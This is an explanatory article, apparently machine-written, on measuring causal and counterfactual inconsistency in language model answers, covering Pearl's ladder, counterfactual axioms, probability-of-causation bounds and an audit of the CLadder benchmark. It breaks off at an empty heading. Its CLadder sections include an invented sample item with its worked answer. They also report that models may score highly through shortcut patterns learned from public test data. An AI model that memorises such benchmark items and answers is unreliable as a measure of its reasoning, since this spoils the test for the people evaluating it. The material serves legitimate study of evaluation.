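# Causal and counterfactual inconsistency in the answers of large language models: what has been measured

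## Causal models and the three kinds of causal question

People ask large language models many questions about causes, such as whether a drug works, what a new tax would do, or whether an accident would have happened anyway. A model's answers to such questions are causally inconsistent if no single arrangement of causes and effects could make them all true, even if each answer looks plausible on its own.

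Suppose a language model answers that 70 percent of patients would recover if all of them took a drug, 40 percent would recover if none of them took it, and 20 percent would recover with the drug but not without it. These answers are inconsistent, though each is plausible on its own. Out of 100 patients, 70 would recover with the drug, and at most 40 of those 70 would also recover without it, so at least 30 would recover only with the drug, not 20.

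A trial could check the 70 and the 40, but not the 20 directly, because the 20 depends on how each patient would fare both with and without the drug, and each patient experiences only one of these. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most research on this subject uses, writes that we cannot test the same patients twice (Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*). A counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, is therefore never on record. Nobody can mark a single counterfactual answer by looking up the truth, but we can check whether it fits with the other answers.

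### A small causal model

To say exactly what "fits" means takes a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, a rule that fixes each variable from its causes and from background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an example with a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Resistance is a background factor: it matters, but nobody records it. The recorded variables follow these rules:

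- High blood pressure: 95 percent of resistant patients have it, and nobody else does.
- Drug (X): doctors prescribe it to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 percent of the rest.
- Survival (Y): a patient who takes the drug survives if resistant and dies if not. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients survive and 30 percent of the others.

The percentages stand for further background factors. Whether an untreated resistant patient survives, for instance, depends on a factor that takes the favourable value with probability 0.7. Once every background factor has a value, the rules determine everything else. The background factors therefore have to include everything besides the drug that affects the outcome. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes this as a collection that may be hard to comprehend, let alone specify.

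A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from high blood pressure to the drug and another from the drug to survival. Resistance is a hidden common cause of blood pressure and survival, which is usually marked with a double-headed arrow between them. The graph holds less information than the rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. It shows which variables depend on which but not how, so the arrow from the drug to survival would look the same if the drug cured everybody.

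An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The intervention do(X=1) replaces the rule for prescribing the drug with "X equals 1" and leaves every other rule unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. A randomised trial does much the same with real patients, since a coin toss, rather than their blood pressure, determines who takes the drug.

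### One question from each rung

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The example's answers look different at each level, which is easier to see by picturing 10,000 patients.

Rung 1, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. Of the 2,900 patients who take the drug, 2,150 survive, so P(Y=1 | X=1) is 74 percent. Of the 7,100 who don't take it, 2,270 survive, which is 32 percent, so the drug appears to save lives.

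Rung 2 is intervention. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, only the resistant quarter would live, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 25 percent. If nobody took it, survival would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40 percent, so the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. It seemed to help on rung 1 only because doctors prescribe it mostly for high blood pressure, and in this population everyone with high blood pressure is resistant.

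Rung 3 covers counterfactual questions, such as whether patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. If Y₁ is the outcome a patient would have with the drug, the probability that one of these patients would have lived is P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0), where X=0 means no drug and Y=0 means death. Pearl computes such quantities in three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what happened. Of the 7,100 untreated patients, 350 are resistant, and 30 percent of those die, which makes 105 deaths. The other 6,750 are not resistant, and 70 percent of them die, which makes 4,725. So among the 4,830 patients who went untreated and died, 2.2 percent were resistant.
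2. Action: intervene. Set X to 1 for these patients and keep their background factors as they were.
3. Prediction: run the rules forward. With the drug, exactly the resistant patients survive, so the answer is 2.2 percent.

Skipping abduction gives 25 percent, the rung 2 figure for patients in general. This is wrong by a factor of more than ten because these patients' deaths are evidence about them, which the general figure leaves out.

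By the same steps, only about 11 percent of the untreated patients who survived would have survived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors were good at choosing whom to treat, although giving the drug to everyone would be a catastrophe. We could not infer the doctors' good judgment from the 15-point loss on rung 2.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, stresses that the procedure defines what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, so the model contains no independent fact against which to check the result. The procedure also assumes that the background factors have the same values in the actual world and the imagined one. Not everyone accepts the counterfactual rung as meaningful, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid among the sceptics.

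### Two drugs that no trial can tell apart

With the full causal model, researchers can calculate the answers to questions on all three rungs, but they rarely have the full model. They have data from rung 1 and perhaps experiments from rung 2, which are not enough to answer rung 3 questions, as an example with two coins shows.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a patient takes a drug (X=1) or not (X=0), and a second fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient. If the drug is inert, the outcome is Y=U, so a patient with U=1 recovers and a patient with U=0 does not, whether or not they take the drug. If the drug is a reversing drug, the outcome is Y=(X xor U), where "xor" (exclusive or) equals 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Patients who don't take the reversing drug still have outcome U, but the drug reverses the outcome for those who take it, curing everyone who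 would have stayed ill and harming everyone who would have recovered.

Half the patients recover with the inert drug and half recover without it. This is also true of the reversing drug, because half the patients have U=0 and half have U=1. P(Y=1) is therefore 0.5 under either intervention for both drugs. Rung 1 data don't distinguish the drugs either, because each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome occurs a quarter of the time in both cases. The drugs differ in how many patients would recover with treatment but not without it, which is none for the inert drug and half for the reversing drug, namely those with U=0.

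The two models give opposite answers about a single patient who had the treatment and died. One implies that the patient would certainly have died without the treatment too, and the other implies that the patient would certainly have lived. Bareinboim and colleagues use this example with a near-identical pair of models. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) retells an everyday version from Pearl, in which a player bets on a fair coin. In one game the player wins by guessing correctly, and in the other the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. The player wins half the time in both games, and no strategy improves the odds. However, a different guess would have turned a loss into a win only in the first game.

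The graph for the inert drug has no arrow from X to Y, but trials can leave the counterfactuals undetermined even when the models share a graph. If a share q of the population responds in the reversing way and the rest do not respond at all, the graph has the arrow for every q above zero. Every trial still returns 50 percent in both arms, while the share who recover only with the drug is q/2, so trials cannot distinguish q=0.1 from q=0.9. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) notes that a treatment could work well on average while making one patient, Alice, worse, and that the modeller's choice between counterfactual assumptions is arbitrary where no test can decide between them.

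Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its rung 1 answers determine all of its rung 2 answers, or that its rung 2 answers determine all of its rung 3 answers. The gap between rungs also grows with the size of the system. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, considers a system of many input-output pairs, each either inert or reversing. With twenty pairs, more than a million sets of counterfactual answers are possible, and no number of interventions on the variables narrows them down.

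The theorem is about the whole set of rung 3 answers, though. Experiments can still determine particular counterfactuals, and when they can't determine one, they may limit its possible values. Such a limit rules out the 20 percent in the opening example.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the share of patients who recover only with the drug, and two related quantities, as follows for a treatment X and an outcome Y that each take the value 0 or 1.

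- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀=0 | X=1, Y=1). Given that the patient took the drug and recovered, how likely is it that the patient would not have recovered without it?
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0). Given that the patient went without the drug and did not recover, how likely is it that the drug would have brought recovery?
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁=1, Y₀=0). How likely is it that a patient, whatever actually happened, would recover with the drug and not without it?

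PN is the relevant quantity in a lawsuit over whether an exposure caused a plaintiff's illness. PS matters more to a policy maker who wants to know what the same exposure would do to people who are still healthy. PN, PS and PNS can differ widely. For the reversing drug, PN and PS are both 1, while PNS is 0.5. In the blood pressure example, with survival as the outcome, PN is 0.30, PS is 0.022 and PNS is 0.075.

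No one of them determines the others, but Tian and Pearl give an equation that ties them together:

PNS = P(X=1, Y=1) × PN + P(X=0, Y=0) × PS

For the blood pressure example, the right-hand side is 0.215 × 0.30 + 0.483 × 0.022, which does come to 0.075. If someone states all three quantities and the two observed frequencies, a reader can check whether those answers contradict each other without knowing the true values.

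To calculate these quantities from trial results, researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the effect. For a drug, this means that nobody who would recover without it would fail to recover with it. Tian and Pearl show that under monotonicity, PNS equals P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), even though nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. For the two-coin drugs this difference is zero, which is right for the inert drug but badly wrong for the reversing one. In the blood pressure example it is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15. A probability cannot be negative, so the trial results alone refute monotonicity, and 22.5 percent of those patients would survive only without the drug. Trial results cannot in general confirm monotonicity, because an inert drug and a reversing drug would both produce the same 50-50 result.

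### What a study of language models might be measuring

A researcher who grades a language model's causal answers may be trying to measure any of four properties, and much confusion comes from treating a score for one property as a score for another.

An answer is externally valid if it agrees with the correct value. For example, a language model's answer that 70 percent of patients would recover on a drug is externally valid if 70 percent would in fact recover. A good trial can supply the correct value on rung 2. On rung 3, the researcher usually needs an assumption such as monotonicity in addition to trial data, and the answer may be graded wrongly if that assumption is false.

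Many test sets avoid the problem by putting a causal model into the question and marking the answer against it, so they measure agreement with the supplied model. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, presents two such test sets, CLadder and Corr2Cause, as pure reasoning tasks independent of empirical knowledge. If a question states the rules of the blood pressure example, the right answer is 2.2 percent regardless of how real drugs behave, and a language model that answers from real medical knowledge is marked wrong. The supplied model can also be too incomplete to determine an answer. If a question reports only a 50-50 trial and asks whether a certain patient would have recovered, neither yes nor no is correct. *CausalT5k* (2026) has a separate label for underdetermined counterfactuals and counts a yes or no answer to them as an error.

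Internal consistency is agreement among the language model's own answers, correct or not. The trio of 70, 40 and 20 percent is inconsistent. With 35 in place of 20 it would be consistent, even if the drug is actually useless. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a language model can get the original question wrong and still be consistent, or get it right and be inconsistent. But answers that are all correct about the same causal model must be consistent with each other, so an inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Checking consistency needs no answer key, which is a considerable advantage for counterfactuals.

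The last property is stability under rewording, which means giving the same answer when the phrasing changes but the content does not. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) tests this by using a second language model to rephrase whole problems while keeping their meaning, probabilities and solution steps. Stability does not guarantee consistency. A language model that answers 70, 40 and 20 percent however the questions are phrased is stable, but its three answers cannot all be correct. Another might answer 70, 40 and 35 percent to one phrasing and 60, 50 and 15 percent to the next. Some causal model fits each set of answers, but no single one fits both.

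## When a set of answers fits no single causal model

Suppose an irrigation pump ran all spring, and a language model answers three questions about that spring.

- Had the pump been off, the soil would have been dry.
- Had the pump been off and the soil dry, the crop would have survived.
- Had the pump been off, the crop would have died.

Suppose X is the pump (0 if off), Z is the soil (0 if dry) and Y is the crop (0 if dead). The answers are then "had X been 0, Z would be 0", "had X and Z both been 0, Y would be 1" and "had X been 0, Y would be 0". Any two of these can be true together, as three imaginary farms show.

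| | Pump off: soil | Pump off and soil dry: crop | Pump off: crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's answers | dry | survives | dies |
| Crop that tolerates drought | dry | survives | survives |
| Crop that needs water | dry | dies | dies |
| Rainy spring, crop that rots in wet soil | wet | survives | dies |

Each farm matches two of the language model's answers, but no farm could match all three. If the soil would be dry anyway with the pump off, keeping it dry by force changes nothing. The two questions about the crop therefore describe the same situation, so they must have the same answer.

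### The axioms of counterfactuals

The answers break an axiom called composition, which David Galles and Judea Pearl study along with two other properties in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). The axiom concerns a single case, with every background factor fixed. Y(x) is the value Y would have if an intervention set X to x, and Y(x, w) is its value if the intervention also set W to w. X may stand for several variables, or for none.

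- **Effectiveness:** X(x, w) = x. A variable has whatever value an intervention gives it.
- **Composition:** if W(x) = w, then Y(x, w) = Y(x). Forcing W to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- **Reversibility:** if Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y. If setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y equals y when nobody sets either of them.

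In the farm example, W is the soil. Composition requires the crop's fate to be the same with the pump off as with the pump off and the soil dry, but the language model answers 1 for one and 0 for the other. When X contains no variables, composition implies that a patient who took a drug and recovered would also have recovered if someone had made them take it.

Reversibility applies only when Y and W are different variables, a condition that *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) adds to the earlier statements of the axiom. Without this condition, the axiom would absurdly imply that Y already had every value it could be set to, because setting Y to y always makes Y equal y.

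Galles and Pearl report that the axioms composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without loops. Sound means that they hold in every such model, and complete means that every other law of counterfactuals in these models follows from them. Completeness makes the axioms useful as a test, because they are enough to derive a contradiction from any list of answers that fits no such model.

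Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* showed that this result relies on more than the two axioms. Galles and Pearl assume a known causal order, with explicit statements about which variables cannot influence which. They also need each variable to have exactly one value under each intervention, which their formal language could not express because it had no "or" or "not". Halpern's theorem replaces the known order with an axiom that rules out loops. If A affects B, B affects C, and so on along a chain, the last variable does not affect A. The axiom has to cover chains of every length. Halpern constructs an example in which each of three variables affects the next in a circle, but no two affect each other, so a tester who compared variables only in pairs would miss the loop.

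Reversibility, the rule that Y(x) = y whenever Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, follows from composition when the causal model has no loops. Without loops, at most one of Y and W affects the other. If W does not affect Y, then Y(x) = Y(x, w) = y. If Y does not affect W, then W(x) = W(x, y) = w. Since W would have been w anyway, composition gives Y(x) = Y(x, w) = y.

In models with feedback, this argument fails, and reversibility has to be a separate axiom. Reversibility holds as long as the rules have exactly one solution under every intervention. In one of Halpern's examples, X copies Y and Y copies X, so the rules have more than one solution. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but without an intervention both could be 0. In *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe the three axioms as necessary and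 sufficient in any causal model. That is too strong, because Halpern's example is a causal model in his widest sense and it breaks reversibility.

A language model's answers can also violate the axiom against loops and still be reasonable. For example, a model may say that more rabbits would mean more wolves, and that more wolves would mean fewer rabbits. Halpern suggests reading such rules as shorthand for a process over time, in which this year's wolves depend on last year's rabbits. That process has no loop. A test that assumes loop-free models should therefore specify a time for each variable.

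### Numbers that no model can produce

Language models often give probabilities instead of a yes or no. In any particular case, at most two of the three pump answers are true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. A model that gives each answer 60 percent is consistent, but one that gives each 90 percent is not, because the total is 2.7.

Limits of this kind are most useful for the probabilities of causation. Suppose a language model answers that 80 percent of patients would recover if everyone took a drug, and 30 percent if nobody did. Let s be the share who would recover only with the drug, which is PNS. Then the other shares are:

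- 0.8 − s who would recover either way
- s − 0.5 who would recover only without the drug
- 0.7 − s who would not recover either way

None of these can be negative, so PNS must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and an answer of 0.9 fits no model. Tian and Pearl call such bounds sharp because every value within them fits some model.

Composition also connects what people observe with what an intervention would do. If 45 percent of all patients take the drug and recover, those same patients would recover if everyone took it. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) therefore cannot be 0.30. If another 15 percent take the drug and fail to recover, it cannot exceed 0.85 either. In general,

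P(X=1, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≤ 1 − P(X=1, Y=0)

The 45 percent here is a share of all patients, not the recovery rate among those who take the drug. So the blood pressure example's 74 percent on rung 1 and 25 percent on rung 2 are consistent, because the treated survivors were only 21.5 percent of all patients. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses composition to derive similar limits for a series of treatments, so that a learning program can spend less effort on options the limits rule out.

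Trial results and observations together can reveal contradictions that neither would reveal alone. For example, the trial results might still be 80 and 30 percent, while out of every 100 patients outside the trial, 45 take the drug and recover, 5 take it and don't recover, 5 recover without it, and 45 neither take it nor recover.

For 80 patients to recover when everyone takes the drug, 35 of the 50 untreated patients would have to recover on it. At most 5 of those 35 recovered without it, so the drug would have rescued between 30 and 35 of the untreated patients who did not recover. For 30 to recover when nobody takes the drug, 25 of the 50 treated patients would have to recover without it. At most 5 of those 25 failed to recover on the drug, so at least 20 of the 45 treated patients who recovered didn't need it, and between 20 and 25 did.

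PNS is therefore between 0.50 and 0.60, and PN, the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the drug, is between 0.44 and 0.56. A PNS of 0.65 is consistent with the trial alone but not with the trial and the observations together.

Some contradictions of this kind involve few numbers. Suppose no common cause distorts the comparison between people exposed to a chemical and unexposed people. Tian and Pearl show that PN is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate of illness among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If a language model answers that the exposure more than doubles the risk, it contradicts itself if it also answers that a typical exposed patient would probably have fallen ill without the exposure. Courts have often used this doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility.

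A further assumption can create further contradictions. If a language model also answers that the drug never prevents a recovery, then in the example above PNS must be exactly 0.5 and the recovery rate outside the trial must be between 30 and 80 percent.

### Checking a whole list of answers

Tian and Pearl derive their bounds by sorting patients into eight groups, according to whether they take the drug, whether they would recover with it and whether they would recover without it. Each answer then becomes an equation or inequality about the sizes of the groups. Standard linear programming software can find sizes that satisfy all the equations and inequalities, or establish that none exist.

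The general version of this test is to check whether any structural causal model makes every statement on a list true. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, and *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) describes how hard it is. If the statements only compare or add probabilities, the problem is NP-complete on all three rungs of the ladder. A computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, but no known method is fast for every list. If the statements also multiply probabilities, as claims of independence do, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

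The problem is easier when there are few variables, as in most questions people ask language models. Ganian and colleagues prove that if the number of variables and the number of values each can take are fixed, the time needed to check a list of statements that don't multiply probabilities grows only polynomially with the list's length, even when the statements are counterfactual. Their method uses one hidden factor to determine which rule every variable follows, then solves a linear program for the probabilities of the factor's values.

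The fixed part of the computation can still be enormous. Suppose the variables are yes-or-no, their causal order is known, and each may depend on all the earlier ones. Two variables then give 8 combinations of rules, three give 128, four give 32,768, and five give more than two billion.

Halpern proves that to check whether any loop-free causal model fits a set of individual yes-or-no counterfactuals, a tester needs to consider only the variables they mention. If no model with just a pump, soil and a crop fits the three answers, then no model that adds pests, weather or any other variable fits them either.

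### Which contradictions survive a different standard

A structural causal model allows only one outcome per intervention once the background factors are fixed. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers this unrealistic. For example, suppose a patient went untreated and died, and might or might not have recovered with treatment. In a standard model, either "the patient would have recovered" or "the patient would still have died" must be true, even if nobody can tell which. A language model that rejects both statements has contradicted itself by this standard. Beckers's models can allow several outcomes for the same intervention and background factors, so a language model can reject both statements without contradicting itself.

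The pump answers are still contradictory under Beckers's logic, which drops the requirement that outcomes be unique but keeps effectiveness, composition and reversibility. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) proposes a different logic, in which a form of reversibility can fail and only a weak form of composition holds. The weak form still makes the pump answers contradictory, because it implies that if dry soil and a dead crop are a possible result of turning off the pump, then a dead crop must be a possible result of turning off the pump and keeping the soil dry.

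The pump answers are acceptable only under a framework as permissive as the one by Halpern and Peters, which Beckers also discusses. It lists the possible outcomes of each intervention separately, with no rules connecting one intervention to another. Adopting it removes most of what makes a set of counterfactual answers testable.

The numerical bounds also hold in nondeterministic models. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that these models allow the same combinations of treatment, outcome with treatment and outcome without it as deterministic models do. A PNS of 0.9 is therefore still impossible in the example with 80 and 30 percent.

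Assumptions about chance can even narrow the range for PNS. Suppose every patient's chance of recovery is between 10 and 90 percent, both with the drug and without it. The method of Watson and Beckers then narrows the range from 0.5–0.7 to 0.54–0.62. If no hidden factor distinguishes the patients, PNS is exactly 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The objection from nondeterminism is therefore strongest against tests that require a yes-or-no answer about a single patient, and it does little to justify answers that give impossible probabilities.

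Another problem is that "had X been different" is ambiguous. It can mean that an intervention changed X and left its causes alone, but people sometimes reason backwards to what would have made X different, which philosophers call backtracking. Suppose the pump shares a power supply with a heater that protects the crop from frost, and that the crop tolerates drought but not frost. If someone had switched off the pump, the soil would have been dry, but the heater would have stayed on and the crop would have survived. But "had the pump been off" may also suggest a power cut, which would have stopped the heater and killed the crop.

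A language model that answers only the last pump question in this way will give the three contradictory answers, even though its understanding of the farm is coherent. The answers conflict if all three questions are about interventions, but the error is in how the model interpreted one question. "If someone had switched off the pump" is a safer wording for a test.

Chance also affects the answers because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Suppose a language model gives the answers for the crop that needs water, but has an independent 10 percent chance of giving the opposite answer to each question. Its most frequent answers are consistent, but about 16 percent of its sets of three answers break composition. If a tester asks each question nine times and takes the majority answer, that share falls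 to about 0.2 percent.

However, taking the majority answer to each question can also create a contradiction. Suppose that in each conversation a language model picks one of the three farms in the table at random and answers all three questions for that farm. Each conversation is coherent. But two of the three farms have dry soil with the pump off, two have a crop that survives with the pump off and the soil dry, and two have a crop that dies with the pump off. The majority answers therefore cannot all be true of one farm. A tester needs to know both how often answers conflict within a conversation and how much they vary between conversations.

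Sampling can make a correct causal model look faulty. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) generated random causal models for testing causal inference software and checked that the models obeyed the laws of causality. With the background factors fixed, the three axioms held every time. For laws about probabilities, they had to compare samples of 50,000 cases, and about 5 percent of the tests failed, mostly by chance. A study that finds contradictions in 5 percent of a language model's answers would also need to show that random variation doesn't explain them.

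*An Explicit World Model Based on Data-First Ontology* (2026) argues that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that it will reach the same conclusion when a question is reworded or when two hypothetical changes come in a different order. The argument is sound, but a model without this guarantee may still be consistent nearly all the time, so only measurement can show how often it fails.

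### Direct scores for language models

No published study appears to score language models directly on all three axioms, or on Tian and Pearl's bounds. Some experiments test related requirements, such as whether effects multiply along a causal chain or whether undoing an intervention restores the original answer.

Researchers have such scores for other kinds of AI model. Monteiro and colleagues tested programs that alter images to show how they would look if a feature had been different. To test composition, they had a program repeatedly "change" a feature to the value it already had, and measured how far the image drifted from the original. To test effectiveness, they used a separate program to check whether the altered feature had the intended value. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also comparing changes made one at a time with the same changes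 made all at once. *CEPAE* (2026) applies the axiom scores to data that unfold over time.

These tests would be easy to put into words. To test composition, for example, one could state that a patient took a drug and recovered, then ask whether the patient would have recovered if they had taken the drug.

The closest available scores for language models come from *OptimismBench* (2026), which covers five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini Flash 3. One set of 50 items tests whether a model rates two events together as more probable than one of them alone, which breaks a rule of ordinary probability. In English, three models never made this error, and the worst, Mistral Large, made it 10 percent of the time. The rule is on rung 1, so a good score doesn't show that a model's answers about interventions or counterfactuals are consistent.

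The models did much worse on 96 items about doses and responses, reversing the expected order in 28 to 33 percent of their English answers. Across ten languages, the rates for three of the models ranged from 26 to 47 percent. These reversals may well be mistakes about the world, but they do not rule out a single causal model, because a structural causal model can have a larger dose do less good than a smaller one, just as more water can kill a crop.

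## CLadder: questions on all three rungs, and what high scores show

CLadder is one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models. Jin and colleagues released it in 2023, with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three rungs of the ladder and the program that generates them. It measures whether answers agree with a supplied causal model. Recent language models get more than 90 percent of the questions right. However, in an October 2026 audit, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues argue that the models most likely do so by exploiting superficial patterns. The audit provides convincing evidence that such patterns exist, but much less convincing evidence that language models depend on them.

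### How CLadder builds a question

The generator picks a causal graph with a few yes-or-no variables, a set of probabilities, a type of query and a story that gives the variables their names. A causal engine, as *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, then calculates the answer, and a template turns everything into English.

Here is an invented question on the same pattern. In a hypothetical school, being behind at the start of the year affects whether a student gets tutoring and whether they pass the final exam. Tutoring also affects whether they pass, and no other factors matter.

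- Among students who were not behind, 80 percent pass without tutoring and 90 percent pass with it.
- Among students who were behind, 30 percent pass without tutoring and 50 percent pass with it.
- Tutoring goes to 10 percent of the students who were not behind and 70 percent of those who were.
- Half of all students were behind.

Does tutoring increase the chance of passing?

Let X be tutoring, Y passing and Z being behind. Since Z affects both X and Y, we have to compare students within each group and then weight the groups by their size, a method called back-door adjustment:

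P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = P(Z=0) × P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=0) + P(Z=1) × P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=1)

If everyone were tutored, this would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70 percent. If no one were tutored, it would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55 percent, so the answer is yes.

That was a rung 2 question. On rung 1, the generator could produce the question "Are students who have tutoring more likely to pass?" Out of 1,000 students, 400 have tutoring, and 220 of them (55 percent) pass. Of the other 600, 405 (67.5 percent) pass. So the answer is no. Students with tutoring pass less often because tutoring goes mostly to students who were already behind.

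A rung 3 question might be whether the students who had tutoring would have been less likely to pass without it. Of those 400 students, 350 were behind, so only 145 (36 percent) would have passed without tutoring, and the answer is yes. CLadder calls this the effect of treatment on the treated. Clarke and colleagues list it under rung 2, but it is a counterfactual question about the students who did have tutoring. Comparing scores by rung therefore requires checking which types of question each rung includes.

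### Scores in 2023 and 2026

In the original experiments, GPT-4 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, when guessing would get about 50 percent. It scored 63 percent on rung 1, 63 percent on rung 2 and 61 percent on rung 3. Rung 1 needs only ordinary probability, but GPT-4 did about as well on the higher rungs, so much of the difficulty may have been in reading the questions and doing the arithmetic.

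Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, which has the model identify the graph, the type of query and the relevant numbers, then derive a formula and calculate the answer. This raised GPT-4's overall score to 70 percent.

For the audit, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions of ten types. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71 percent overall. Its scores by type ranged from 98.5 percent on the average effect of an intervention to 38 percent on a small set about which variables to adjust for, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions.

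GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 81 percent when it answered directly and 95 percent when it could reason at length first. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 90 percent, but only with reasoning.

### Patterns that give away the answer

A much quicker way to answer the question about tutoring is to compare the first two numbers, 80 and 90 percent, and answer yes because the second is higher. This ignores the graph and the other five numbers.

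Clarke and colleagues found that the same trick works on nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects, including some that give seven probabilities. A model only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Questions about the effect of treatment on the treated have a very similar pattern.

The trick works because of how the generator chooses its numbers. Suppose tutoring instead lowered the pass rate from 85 to 80 percent among students who were not behind, but still raised it from 30 to 50 percent among those who were. Tutoring would then raise the overall rate from 57.5 to 65 percent, but comparing only the first two numbers would make it look harmful. If CLadder had many questions like this, it could distinguish a model that uses the trick from one that does the calculation.

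Knowing which story a question uses is also often enough to predict the answer. In CLadder's easy version, the direction of each effect is consistent across all 37 stories with real words, and the hard version systematically reverses the directions.

Some patterns on the audit's list are not flaws, though. In some of CLadder's graphs, two variables have a common effect but no influence on each other. If a question asks whether one affects the other, the answer is always no, and a model that reads this off the graph is using good causal reasoning. The same is true of the collider bias questions, which report a correlation that appears only because someone selected cases by the common effect. The generator never uses the size of the correlation to work out the answer, and a person who understood the problem wouldn't either.

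To test how well patterns alone could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether phrases such as "more likely" appeared. It had no description of the graph. It scored 87 percent on questions it had not seen in training, higher than any of the language models that answered without reasoning.

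If a score of 87 percent on CLadder is possible without any causal reasoning, then that score is no evidence of causal reasoning. But language models may get their scores in a different way from the forest, and the results for individual types of question suggest that they often do.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
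| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 94.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 94.7 |

Collider bias questions have the simplest pattern in the test, because the answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect". The forest learned this pattern perfectly. GPT-5.2 scored only 59 percent on these questions even with reasoning, though it should have picked up the pattern if it had learned CLadder's patterns in training. On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules replace probabilities, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94 percent. The patterns the forest learned cannot explain that score, although a subtler one might.

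Reasoning also raised the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 to 15 points. A model that had already learned the shortcut of comparing two numbers would have little need to reason at length. But a model could also find a shortcut while reasoning, so this evidence isn't decisive.

On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, all three models scored between 88.3 and 88.6 percent with reasoning, while the forest scored 99. Such similar scores from different models may mean that the answer key is wrong or debatable for some of the questions. Comparing which questions each model missed would help to settle this.

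### Whether models have seen CLadder before

The audit's explanation holds only if language models have learned the patterns somewhere. Clarke and colleagues point out that CLadder has been public since 2023 and that many copies are online. More than 20 other studies have used its data. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked.

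Models can learn from such data. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on CLadder's public questions. The models had probably seen little or none of this data before, and their initial scores were between 52 and 64 percent. All four scored above 80 percent on the newly generated questions after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94 percent after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial learning, since they would expect a larger model to learn real causal reasoning faster.

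GPT-5.5's scores don't show whether it had similar training. With reasoning, it got 94.7 percent on the new questions and between 94.1 and 95.2 percent on the four public sets, so it did not depend on remembering individual questions. But the public and new questions come from the same generator, so a model that had learned the generator's patterns would do as well on them as a model that could reason.

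### Questions with parts missing

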